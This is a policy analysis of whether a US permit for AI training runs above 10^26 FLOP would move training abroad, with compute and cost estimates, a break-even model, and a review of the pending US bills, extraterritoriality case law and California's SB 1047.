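# Would a national permit for large AI training runs move the training abroad?

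## What a training permit covers and when moving a run pays

A training permit is a government approval that a developer must hold before it starts training an artificial intelligence (AI) model above a set size. Several bills in the United States would introduce one. Its purpose is to let the government decide which developers may begin work on frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models.

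A permit is binding only as far as the issuing state's authority extends, but the chips used to train a model can be almost anywhere with enough electricity and a good network connection. Training in another country to escape a rule at home is called location arbitrage. If many developers do this, the permit changes where training happens but has little effect on who does it. How much training moves abroad depends on the permit's legal basis and on what moving costs.

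### Training compute and the threshold

Permit proposals usually define a run's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is commonly measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and 10^26 FLOP is a recurring threshold in American rules. A run above the threshold is a threshold-scale run.

Training compute is the total number of operations performed in a training run, not the speed of the chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip capable of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips and weeks gives the compute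 of the whole run.

Regulators like to measure training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can confirm it afterwards without disclosing how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. But it is a crude guide to danger. More compute generally yields a more capable model, but algorithms improve too. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that estimates this improvement is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^24 in three years. A developer willing to wait could then reach it below a fixed threshold and would have no need to go abroad.

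There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on broad data, because the later stages that refine a model usually added about 1 per cent in the cases they knew. Their figure dates from 2024 and may be far too low for models that go through long reinforcement learning after pre-training. The EU AI Act counts all compute used to enhance the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A permit law that counts only pre-training would leave out the later stages wherever they happen, while one that counts every stage would require the regulator to add up work that a developer may have split between countries.

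### Notification, permit and release approval

Existing compute thresholds have mostly triggered duties to inform. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and share the results of adversarial testing. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and requires providers above it to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Neither the order nor the Act made developers wait for approval before starting a training run.

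A training permit would give developers a reason to move runs abroad. A developer would have to apply and wait for government approval before starting a run, and until then its chips would sit idle or do other work. The delay and the risk of refusal would both be new, and developers would face them only where the permit applies.

Developers need release approval later, before they sell a finished model or make it available, wherever the training took place. The regulator can then test the model, which does not exist at the permit stage. Heim and Koessler note that capability evaluations and user numbers are not available early enough to serve as a first filter, so a permit office has to judge the applicant's plans, security and record with earlier models. They recommend using compute thresholds to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but advise against basing the required safety measures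 on compute alone. A permit office would be following that advice if it used 10^26 to select applications to examine, but not if it refused every run above 10^26.

A release approval that applies the same tests to every model gives a developer no reason to train abroad, because it faces the same application and wait when it brings the model back. However, the model already exists by then, and a developer that fails the tests can still use it internally or sell it in other countries. A training permit can stop a model from being built, but only if the state has authority over the training run.

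### Four grounds of authority

A state can claim that authority on four grounds. For a place rule, the ground is that the computing happens on the country's territory. Enforcement is fairly simple because inspectors can visit the building and cut off its power. But a developer can avoid the rule through remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, without owning or importing any.

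A developer rule applies to a country's citizens and companies wherever they train. An American company that rents chips in Norway would still be subject to an American developer rule. But violations would be harder to detect, because the machines and many of the records would be under foreign control.

A market rule applies when a developer offers its model to users in the country. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, summarising their research for *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, treat AI regulation as a game of successive moves. A government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the government then tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad, for instance through an "effects-based" regime that covers foreign conduct with consequences at home. A company that finds the extended law too costly can still withdraw from the market, so the state's leverage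 depends on how much the country's customers are worth to the company.

An input rule applies to a training run because the run uses controlled chips, software or services. The United States has an unusually strong version in the foreign direct product rule, an export rule that covers goods made abroad with US technology. It can put a chip made in a foreign factory under US control even if the chip never passes through the United States.

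Extending the law in these ways involves a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, which Lancieri (2025) describes in *AI regulation*. A government that regulates only its own territory accepts some evasion. If several governments each extend their rules, developers may have to build separate products for separate markets or stay out of some of them.

### Three kinds of displacement

"Moving abroad" can mean three different things. In the mildest case, a domestic firm rents computing in another country while its headquarters, researchers and owners stay where they are. Large developers already use other companies' machines. OpenAI, for example, relies on capacity rented from cloud companies, in 2026 principally Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A developer that rents may only need to change a contract to move a run.

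Moving the headquarters is a much larger step. The firm becomes a company of another country, perhaps with new investors and new tax obligations, and some of its staff will refuse to go. The last possibility is that nobody moves, but the government refuses a domestic applicant a permit, and a foreign newcomer trains a comparable model and takes the customers the applicant would have had.

The four grounds cover these events unequally.

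| Ground of the rule | Domestic firm rents computing abroad | Firm moves headquarters and training abroad | Foreign newcomer replaces a refused firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Escapes | Escapes | Outside the rule |
| Developer | Covered | Escapes, unless the rule also binds citizens who work for it | Outside the rule |
| Market | Covered if it sells in the country | Covered if it sells in the country | Covered if it sells in the country |
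| Input | Covered if it uses controlled inputs | Covered if it uses controlled inputs | Covered if it uses controlled inputs |

Economists measure the overall effect as leakage, the share of a restricted activity that reappears in places the restriction does not cover. If a permit rule prevents ten runs at home and causes four comparable runs abroad, leakage is 40 per cent. Whether the screening has failed depends on who carries out those four runs. The permit has failed to stop the runs it was meant to stop if they belong to applicants the government refused, or to foreign replacements for them, but not if they belong to firms that would have obtained a permit and went abroad to save time.

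### The size of a 10^26 FLOP run

How much equipment would a developer have to find abroad? Assume a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and assume that the run achieves 40 per cent of this, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The run then needs

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. Over 90 days that means about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site draws roughly 45 megawatts. At $2–3 a chip-hour the computing costs $140–210 million.

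The power figure is slightly low compared with recent sites. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, puts the computing capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle at about 700,000 H100s, on 1.1 gigawatts of power. At that rate of 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the run would need about 50 megawatts. Newer chips would lower the requirement again. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts each. A GB300 does about two and a half times the training work of an H100, so some 13,000 of them, drawing about 27 megawatts, could finish the same run in 90 days.

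Prices have risen during 2026, and the upper half of the $2–3 range now looks more realistic than the lower. SemiAnalysis reported that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and the price table in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.10–2.70 for April. By August the market rate was close to $3, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October and the median advertised rate at $3.53. Customers who want chips without a long commitment pay more. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price to $4.50, effective 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026), and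 at that rate the run would cost about $310 million. Using newer chips would not change the cost much. The B200 rented for $5.50–5.80 an hour in August, according to Silicon Data, and does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so the run would cost about $170–180 million.

Computing abroad is not necessarily more expensive. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports an offer in eastern China of about 14.58 yuan per chip-hour, or roughly two dollars. This is a single quote for a five-year lease that nobody had yet signed, so it shows little more than that prices abroad can be roughly comparable to those at home.

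Availability is the harder constraint. When SemiAnalysis tried to find just 64 H100s or similar H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. AI laboratories do rent blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts, but typically for four or five years. A threshold-scale run would need about the smallest of these blocks, and the market seldom offers one for only 90 days. Firms that already hold capacity abroad could move a run quickly. Others would have to commit to renting for years or wait for construction, which Epoch AI (2026) estimates takes about two years for a gigawatt-scale site.

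A training run of 10^26 FLOP is no longer large by the standards of the leading developers. Grok-3, released by Elon Musk's xAI in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed that level, and Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions above, that run would occupy 160,000 H100s for 90 days, draw about 225 megawatts and cost $0.7–1.0 billion. Some 2026 models are probably larger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, but this is a commentator's guess and no developer has confirmed it.

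Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* expects a return to the trend. It also notes that data centre construction continued in the meantime, so developers have more computing available relative to the size of a run. By Epoch AI's count, the largest known data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days.

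OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, roughly forty times what a threshold-scale run draws. It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A threshold-scale run costs $140–210 million, less than half of one per cent of that. Epoch AI also estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments below the threshold need no permit, so a firm in this position could keep its researchers and most of its computing at home and send only the final run abroad.

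### The break-even condition

Whether it would do so is a matter of comparing two outcomes. Let V be the value of the finished model to the developer and p the chance that the government refuses the permit. Let C be the cost of complying with the permit procedure and D the cost of the delay. A developer that stays and applies can expect (1 − p) × V − C − D. If it moves, it pays a moving cost M, loses sales S that depend on holding the permit, and faces expected penalties F, which leaves V − M − S − F. Moving is the better choice when

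C + D + p × V > M + S + F.

The left side is everything the permit costs a developer that stays, and the right side is everything it costs to avoid the permit. Lancieri and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms, saying that companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs more or when they fear that the regulator will later escalate. In the formula, F includes this fear of escalation.

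The moving cost M includes only the extra expense of training abroad, since the developer has to pay for computing in either place. Even if foreign chips cost twice the domestic price of $2–3 per chip-hour, a threshold-scale run would cost only $140–210 million more abroad. The rest of M is new contracts, data transfer, security at an unfamiliar site, and perhaps a lease that outlasts the run. M would be far higher for a firm that moves its headquarters.

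The figures in this example are all invented. Compliance costs $0.02 billion, delay costs $0.9 billion, and moving the run costs $0.5 billion. The model is worth $10 billion, the chance of refusal is 10 per cent, and there are no penalties.

| Invented case | Cost of staying, $bn | Cost of moving, $bn | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place rule, 10% chance of refusal | 0.02 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.92 | 0.5 | Move |
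| Sales forfeited without approval, 10% chance of refusal | 0.02 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.92 | 0.5 + 6.0 = 6.5 | Stay |
| Sales forfeited without approval, refusal certain | 0.02 + 0.9 + 10.0 = 10.92 | 0.5 + 6.0 = 6.5 | Move |

Under the place rule, the firm would leave even if it were sure of approval, because compliance and delay together cost $0.92 billion and moving costs $0.5 billion. A faster procedure could keep such a firm at home. If the $0.9 billion cost of delay assumes a three-month wait, cutting the wait to one month would lower the total cost of staying to $0.32 billion. The shorter wait would not keep a firm with a 10 per cent chance of refusal, because its expected cost of staying would still be $1.32 billion.

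The loss of $6 billion in sales changes the decision for most applicants. With that loss on the right-hand side, a developer leaves only if it puts its chance of refusal, p, above about 56 per cent. The main weakness of a permit as a screen is that the developers it exists to stop have the strongest reason to leave, because p is highest for them while C and D are much the same for every applicant. Careful firms stay and bear the cost of the procedure.

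A developer certain of refusal could skip the application and choose between moving the run and giving up the model. In the example, moving still leaves it $3.5 billion better off than giving up. To reverse that, the state would have to put more than $9.5 billion of the model's $10 billion at risk through lost sales and penalties, which is hard to do if the model has customers in many countries.

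The example treats the chance of refusal as fixed, which is probably too pessimistic. A government may refuse an applicant for faults that the developer could fix by spending more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has an 80 per cent chance of refusal. Its expected cost of staying is $8.92 billion, against $6.5 billion for moving, so it leaves. If spending another $1 billion on security and testing would cut the chance of refusal to 20 per cent, the expected cost of staying would fall to $3.92 billion, including that spending, and the developer would do better to stay and apply. A permit backed by a market rule could therefore lead some developers to improve their security and testing instead of leaving. A place rule alone gives them much less reason to do so, because they can still move cheaply.

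Whether moving pays also depends heavily on the size of S. Lancieri and colleagues point out that Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU, a large market, made them mandatory. They also note that Meta and Apple have delayed their latest AI models in Europe or kept them out, citing legal uncertainty, so the prospect of losing a rich market does not always make companies comply. S is very small for a developer that gives its model weights away or builds the model for a foreign government, because it has few sales in the permit country to lose. A ban on sales there would not stop it from moving. Only a developer rule with serious penalties, or an input rule that denies it the chips, adds much to its cost of moving.

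A foreign newcomer has no run to move and needs no permit, so the condition does not apply to it. It has to decide whether its model will earn more than it costs to build, which becomes more likely if the permit country removes a competitor by refusing it a permit. A market rule can also stop the newcomer from selling in the permit country, but the newcomer can still sell in the rest of the world. If those sales would pay for the model, only control over the chips could prevent the run.

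## US bills that would require approval, and whom they reach

Members of the US Congress have proposed three bills that would impose federal checks on developers of frontier models, none of which has become law. Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would require a permit for training. The two older bills apply mainly when a model is released, although some of their duties begin earlier. All three regulate models and developers, whereas the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) concerns data centers.

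### S. 5616: a power to block release

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on 19 December 2024. It lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended. The bill would have created an office in the Department of Commerce to review AI models only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

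S. 5616 would cover a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, it is "accessible to users in the United States", and it is either general-purpose or designed for a sensitive field such as biology or nuclear development. These conditions apply regardless of where the chips are or the developer's nationality, so training a model abroad would not exempt it if US users can access it.

A developer that wants to release such a model must first evaluate it with the office's test and submit the results. The office may then open a review, which it must finish within 90 days, and may prohibit the release if it finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks. The developer can ask for a second review and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with 90 days for each, so using every stage could take about nine months. The developer's chips would be free for other work in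 the meantime, so the delay would cost less than an equally long wait for a training permit.

The bill makes it an offence to release a model that the office has already prohibited. Anyone who does so knowingly faces up to ten years in prison, and any breach of the bill's terms can bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not require developers to hold a model back during the review. The Department of Commerce could require them to wait by setting timelines in regulations. Otherwise, a developer could release a model before the office decided whether to prohibit it.

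Several duties in section 8 of the bill begin well before release, though nobody needs permission to start a training run. A developer must follow federal standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming (structured attempts to make a model produce harmful output). The red-teaming standards cover training itself, including how the developer selects and processes data. The definition of a developer includes anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run". Sellers of advanced chips and cloud companies must check the identity of foreign customers, and owners of large data centres must report where their sites are.

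Read literally, the definition excludes a model until its release, because no one can access it during training, so these early duties may not apply. A court would probably include a model that the developer intends to offer to US users, because otherwise there would be nothing to review before release. That reading would not cover a model that the developer intends to keep to itself.

The threshold for reporting data centres is also high, at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at the speed assumed in the earlier calculation. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s, so a developer could do it at a site that nobody has to report.

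The bill's duties on developers apply to any person, American or not. The bill counts the foreign branch of an American entity as a "United States person", but this does not create a developer rule, because the term is used only to decide which customers are foreign when chip sellers and cloud companies check identities. An American laboratory's own branch in Abu Dhabi would be exempt from those checks. A subsidiary set up under Emirati law would have to go through them because it is a separate company.

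The bill is a weak way to screen new entrants, because the office would examine one model at a time, after the developer had paid to train it. Its sponsors seem to have wanted it that way, since the bill opens by declaring that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

### S. 2938: compulsory evaluation

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and would face fines starting at $1 million a day.

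The department would test the system and report on the risks but could not reject it, so a developer that cooperates could release its model even after a bad report. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, notes that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory authority, but calls the compulsory disclosure a de facto regulatory scheme and expects it to become an active one. That expectation has some basis, because the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing and proposals for monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing.

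S. 2938 defines a developer more broadly than S. 5616. The definition includes anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, again "including by taking steps to initiate a training run". It does not require that Americans have access to the system. The duty to take part can therefore begin before release, and may apply to a model that the developer never releases.

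A fine of $1 million a day is the minimum in S. 2938 and the maximum in S. 5616. That comes to $365 million a year, which a developer might treat as an operating cost if its model were worth $10 billion, as in the previous section's invented example. A court applying S. 2938 could impose a much larger fine. S. 2938 has attracted little support. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed two cosponsors and no movement beyond the Senate Commerce Committee.

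### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The bills are numbered S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, according to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The Act would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI, and set up a permit system to follow the pause.

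The ban covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have defined such AI in different ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their announcement at introduction, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The difference could matter a great deal to a developer whose model is near human level.

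The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already out. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the first step as government authorisation to develop a model, so a developer would need both a training permit and a release approval.

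A threshold of 10^25 also covers runs that are much easier to move, because many more data centres abroad could host them. On the earlier assumptions, a run of that size needs about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, draws some 4.5 megawatts and costs $14–21 million.

During the pause no developer can get a permit, however careful it is, so the pause does not screen developers. Nobody can predict how long it would last, because that depends on how quickly the government hires staff and writes rules. In the invented example, a three-month wait cost $0.9 billion, or $0.3 billion a month, and moving cost $6.5 billion, including lost American sales. At that rate, moving becomes cheaper once a developer expects the pause to last about 22 months, even if it is sure of getting a permit at the end. This holds only if the pause would not still apply to the developer after it moves abroad.

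Some developers might also doubt that they could ever get a permit. The bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that AI already in use has the forbidden traits by the sponsors' own account. If the department agreed, it would have to refuse permits to most frontier developers. It might instead accept a model once the developer had removed the trait, since the sponsors' summary says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

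The penalties are far heavier than in the Senate's older bills. Decision-makers who recklessly break certain provisions could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve an offending company and confiscate its assets, according to HK01's Chinese-language report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. HK01 says the ban also covers owning or funding superintelligence and systems with the precursor traits. An American investor who funded such a system abroad would be sending money from the United States, so prosecutors could act on the payment at home. The funding ban would not cover a threshold-scale run without the banned traits.

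The Sanders and Casar proposal appears to be a domestic rule supplemented by diplomacy. Tom's Guide describes a prohibition on developing superintelligence "in the United States". For other countries, Sanders and Casar propose international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls. Their summary doesn't mention requiring American companies to get a US permit for training runs abroad. The ban applies to any "person or entity", but such general wording is rarely enough to make a US statute apply outside the country.

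The bill's political outlook changed on 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reported. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), carrying an Associated Press report, had described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban. Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the election. If the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce them again. President Trump could veto a new version, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. His Executive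 Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard.

### When US law applies abroad

Congress can regulate what people do in other countries, but American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly shows otherwise. This rule, called the presumption against extraterritoriality, exists partly to avoid clashes with foreign law that Congress did not intend.

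The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) and *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). A court first looks for a clear, affirmative indication that the statute applies abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct Congress set out to regulate or the interest it set out to protect. The statute applies if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States, even if much else happened abroad. In *Morrison*, Australian investors who had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange could not sue under the main American law against securities fraud. Some of the alleged deception took place in Florida, but the law's focus was on share dealing in the United States.

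Broad language is not enough to overcome the presumption that US statutes apply only within the United States. The Supreme Court has held more than once that a reference to "foreign commerce", the phrase on which S. 2938 depends, does not make a statute apply abroad. Words such as "any person" are also insufficient, since Congress may have meant only persons in the United States.

Congress can extend a law to conduct abroad by saying so expressly. In 1991 the Supreme Court decided that federal law against employment discrimination did not protect an American who worked for an American company in Saudi Arabia. Congress amended the law the same year to cover US citizens who work abroad for American-controlled employers. The Atomic Energy Act forbids any person "inside or outside of the United States" to take part in developing an atomic weapon without authority, and expressly gives the United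 States jurisdiction over its nationals who do so abroad. Sanders and Casar compare the penalties in their bill with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, so that act would be an obvious model for the bill's geographical reach too.

A training permit could follow it by prohibiting an unapproved run "inside or outside the United States" by any US person or any company that a US person controls. The prohibition would have to cover controlled companies because a laboratory could otherwise set up a subsidiary in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), have it sign the chip contract, and argue that no US person had carried out the run.

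An American laboratory that only rents computing abroad might still be covered, even if the bill has no express clause on training abroad. Suppose its engineers stay in San Francisco, where they design the model, write the code and start the run by remote access. Under S. 2938, each of these acts can make the laboratory a developer, so a court could find that the relevant conduct took place in the United States. That argument would be harder to make if the engineers had also moved abroad, and it would fail if Congress had worded the permit requirement as a rule about computing in American data centres.

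Rules on release seldom need express wording to cover models trained abroad, because offering a model to American customers is conduct in the United States. But the offer has to reach the country. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Supreme Court held that American trademark law covers infringing use only in US commerce, even if sales abroad confuse American consumers. By the same reasoning, a release rule would not cover a model sold only in Asia, even if somebody later used it to harm Americans.

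### Four test cases

The bills can be compared by applying them to four cases. In the first, an American laboratory trains a model in the UAE and sells it in the United States. In the second, the same laboratory trains a model in the UAE but uses it only internally. In the third, a foreign newcomer trains a model on American chips and publishes the weights. In the fourth, another foreign newcomer trains a model on Chinese chips and sells it only outside the United States. Each model takes more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and none has the traits that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban outright.

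| Case | S. 5616 | S. 2938 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory trains in the UAE, sells in the US | Covered: evaluation, notice and possible ban on release | Covered: must join the programme before release | Release needs approval; a permit for the run only if the law applies to training abroad |
| Same laboratory, internal use only | No review; duties during training doubtful | Probably covered if US staff direct the work | No approval for public release; a permit for the run only if the law applies to training abroad |
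| Foreign newcomer, US chips, published weights | Covered on paper; seller must check the chip buyer | Probably covered on paper | Release in the US needs approval; training abroad probably outside |
| Foreign newcomer, Chinese chips, no US sales | Outside | Outside | Outside, except through diplomacy or export controls |

An American laboratory that sells at home gains nothing from training in the UAE under either of the older bills. It could gain a lot under the Sanders–Casar bill if the pause doesn't cover training abroad, because it could build its model while competitors at home waited, then apply for release approval when the department opened. Congress could remove this advantage by refusing release approval to any model trained abroad during the pause.

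Under S. 5616, a laboratory that uses its model only internally would not trigger the review, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". The office therefore could not prohibit the use. The standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity might still apply, because the laboratory's American employees are arguably users in the United States, which would make the model covered. S. 2938 is more likely to cover internal use, because its definition of a developer does not depend on release. The laboratory could still object that it did not build the model for use in commerce, but a court might answer that a company which uses a model to write software for sale is using it commercially.

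The gap matters most for AI that develops new AI in place of humans. In the Orlando Advocate text, Casar lists this among the dangerous capabilities that his bill would halt immediately. A company would probably use such a system internally first, and at that stage only the bill's training permit and its ban on dangerous capabilities could apply to it.

Both older bills treat an open-source release as deployment, so their wording covers a newcomer that publishes its weights. Enforcement could be difficult, because the developer may have no American office, assets or customers, and nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. If the developer uploads them to a server abroad, it can also argue that the release took place there. Using American chips does not change its position much. S. 5616 requires the seller to identify the buyer and the chips' destination, and to report customers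 who may threaten national security, but it contains no power to stop the sale.

American companies that adapt the published model are easier to reach. S. 5616 counts a company that fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, and S. 2938 does the same for a company that substantially modifies one. Such a company would have to evaluate the model or join the programme before offering its own version. The government could therefore restrict commercial use of a foreign model in the United States even if it had no power over the firm that trained it. But it could not stop individuals from running the original weights on their own machines.

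None of the three bills covers the newcomer with Chinese chips and no American customers. But refusing to sell to Americans may not be enough to avoid S. 5616, which applies to a model that is "accessible" to users in the United States. Many people can get around a block on American internet addresses, so the office would have to decide how much a developer must do to keep Americans out.

### The argument that developers will leave

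Opponents of approval rules make two different predictions: that American developers will move their training or headquarters abroad, or that they will stay, slow down and lose customers to foreign competitors.

A company can credibly threaten to move its training abroad if a permit applies only to domestic computing. The threat is much less credible against S. 5616 or S. 2938, because a company can avoid those bills only by giving up its American sales. An American laboratory would usually lose far more by doing that than by going through a 90-day review.

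Company leaders have been inconsistent about how much harm approval would do. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told another Senate panel that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times listed him with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI among the technology leaders at odds with Trump over calls for greater oversight. Developers know their own costs best, but they have an interest in exaggerating them while a bill is under discussion.

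The prediction about foreign competitors is harder to answer. Critics of the Sanders–Casar bill warn that slower development would weaken the United States against its rivals, and Trump describes AI as a winner-take-all race with China. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. These are good reasons to distrust voluntary restraint, but they do not show that a foreign competitor would slow down too.

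The legal scholar Gilad Abiri addresses the competitive argument in "Mutually Assured Deregulation" (2025). He calls the belief that a country can gain security by removing safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that this belief rests on three false promises: a lasting technological lead, faster innovation and greater national security.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. He argues that an advantage lasting only months does not justify giving up lasting protection. The figures predate the 2026 models, but the more serious problem is that they can also support an argument against permits. If foreign developers are only months behind, one of them can quickly replace an American firm that is refused a permit, so a short lead also makes unilateral screening less effective.

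Abiri also disputes that rules slow innovation. He argues that clear requirements reduce uncertainty and that investment often flows to regulated markets. His example is the car industry, where environmental standards did not destroy manufacturers and helped create Tesla and BYD. But most car standards apply to every vehicle sold in a country, wherever it was built. The example therefore supports an approval that both American and foreign developers need before they can sell, but gives little support to a training permit that binds only domestic firms. Clear rules also don't help a developer that expects a refusal, because they make the refusal more certain.

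Abiri argues that countries which race to deregulate all end up less secure, because unsafe systems spread information warfare tools and knowledge about biological weapons across borders. This is a strong reason for governments to act together. Whether one government's permit would reduce the number of dangerous systems, or leave the same number in the hands of other developers, depends on how many capable developers are outside its reach. Abiri's figures suggest that this number is growing.

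### SB 1047 and the threat to leave California

In 2024, California debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated large AI models without requiring a permit to train or release them. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause catastrophic harm.

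According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill would have applied to every AI company doing business in California. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas and its training to Norway would still have had to comply in order to sell to Californians.

Opponents still warned that companies would leave. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead California's engineers and entrepreneurs to look for opportunities elsewhere. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving, and that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and been wrong. Eight California Democrats in Congress warned Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models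 from the state. A company that incorporated elsewhere would still have been covered. A company could have avoided the bill by withholding its models from California, but it would have lost a market of nearly 40 million people.

Kwon's warning was about people as much as companies, and Wiener's reply does not fully answer it. Founders deciding where to start a company may avoid a state that looks hostile to AI, even if its law would apply to the company anyway, and engineers may follow them. This would hurt California's economy, but it would not weaken the bill as a safety measure, because developers would still have to meet its requirements.

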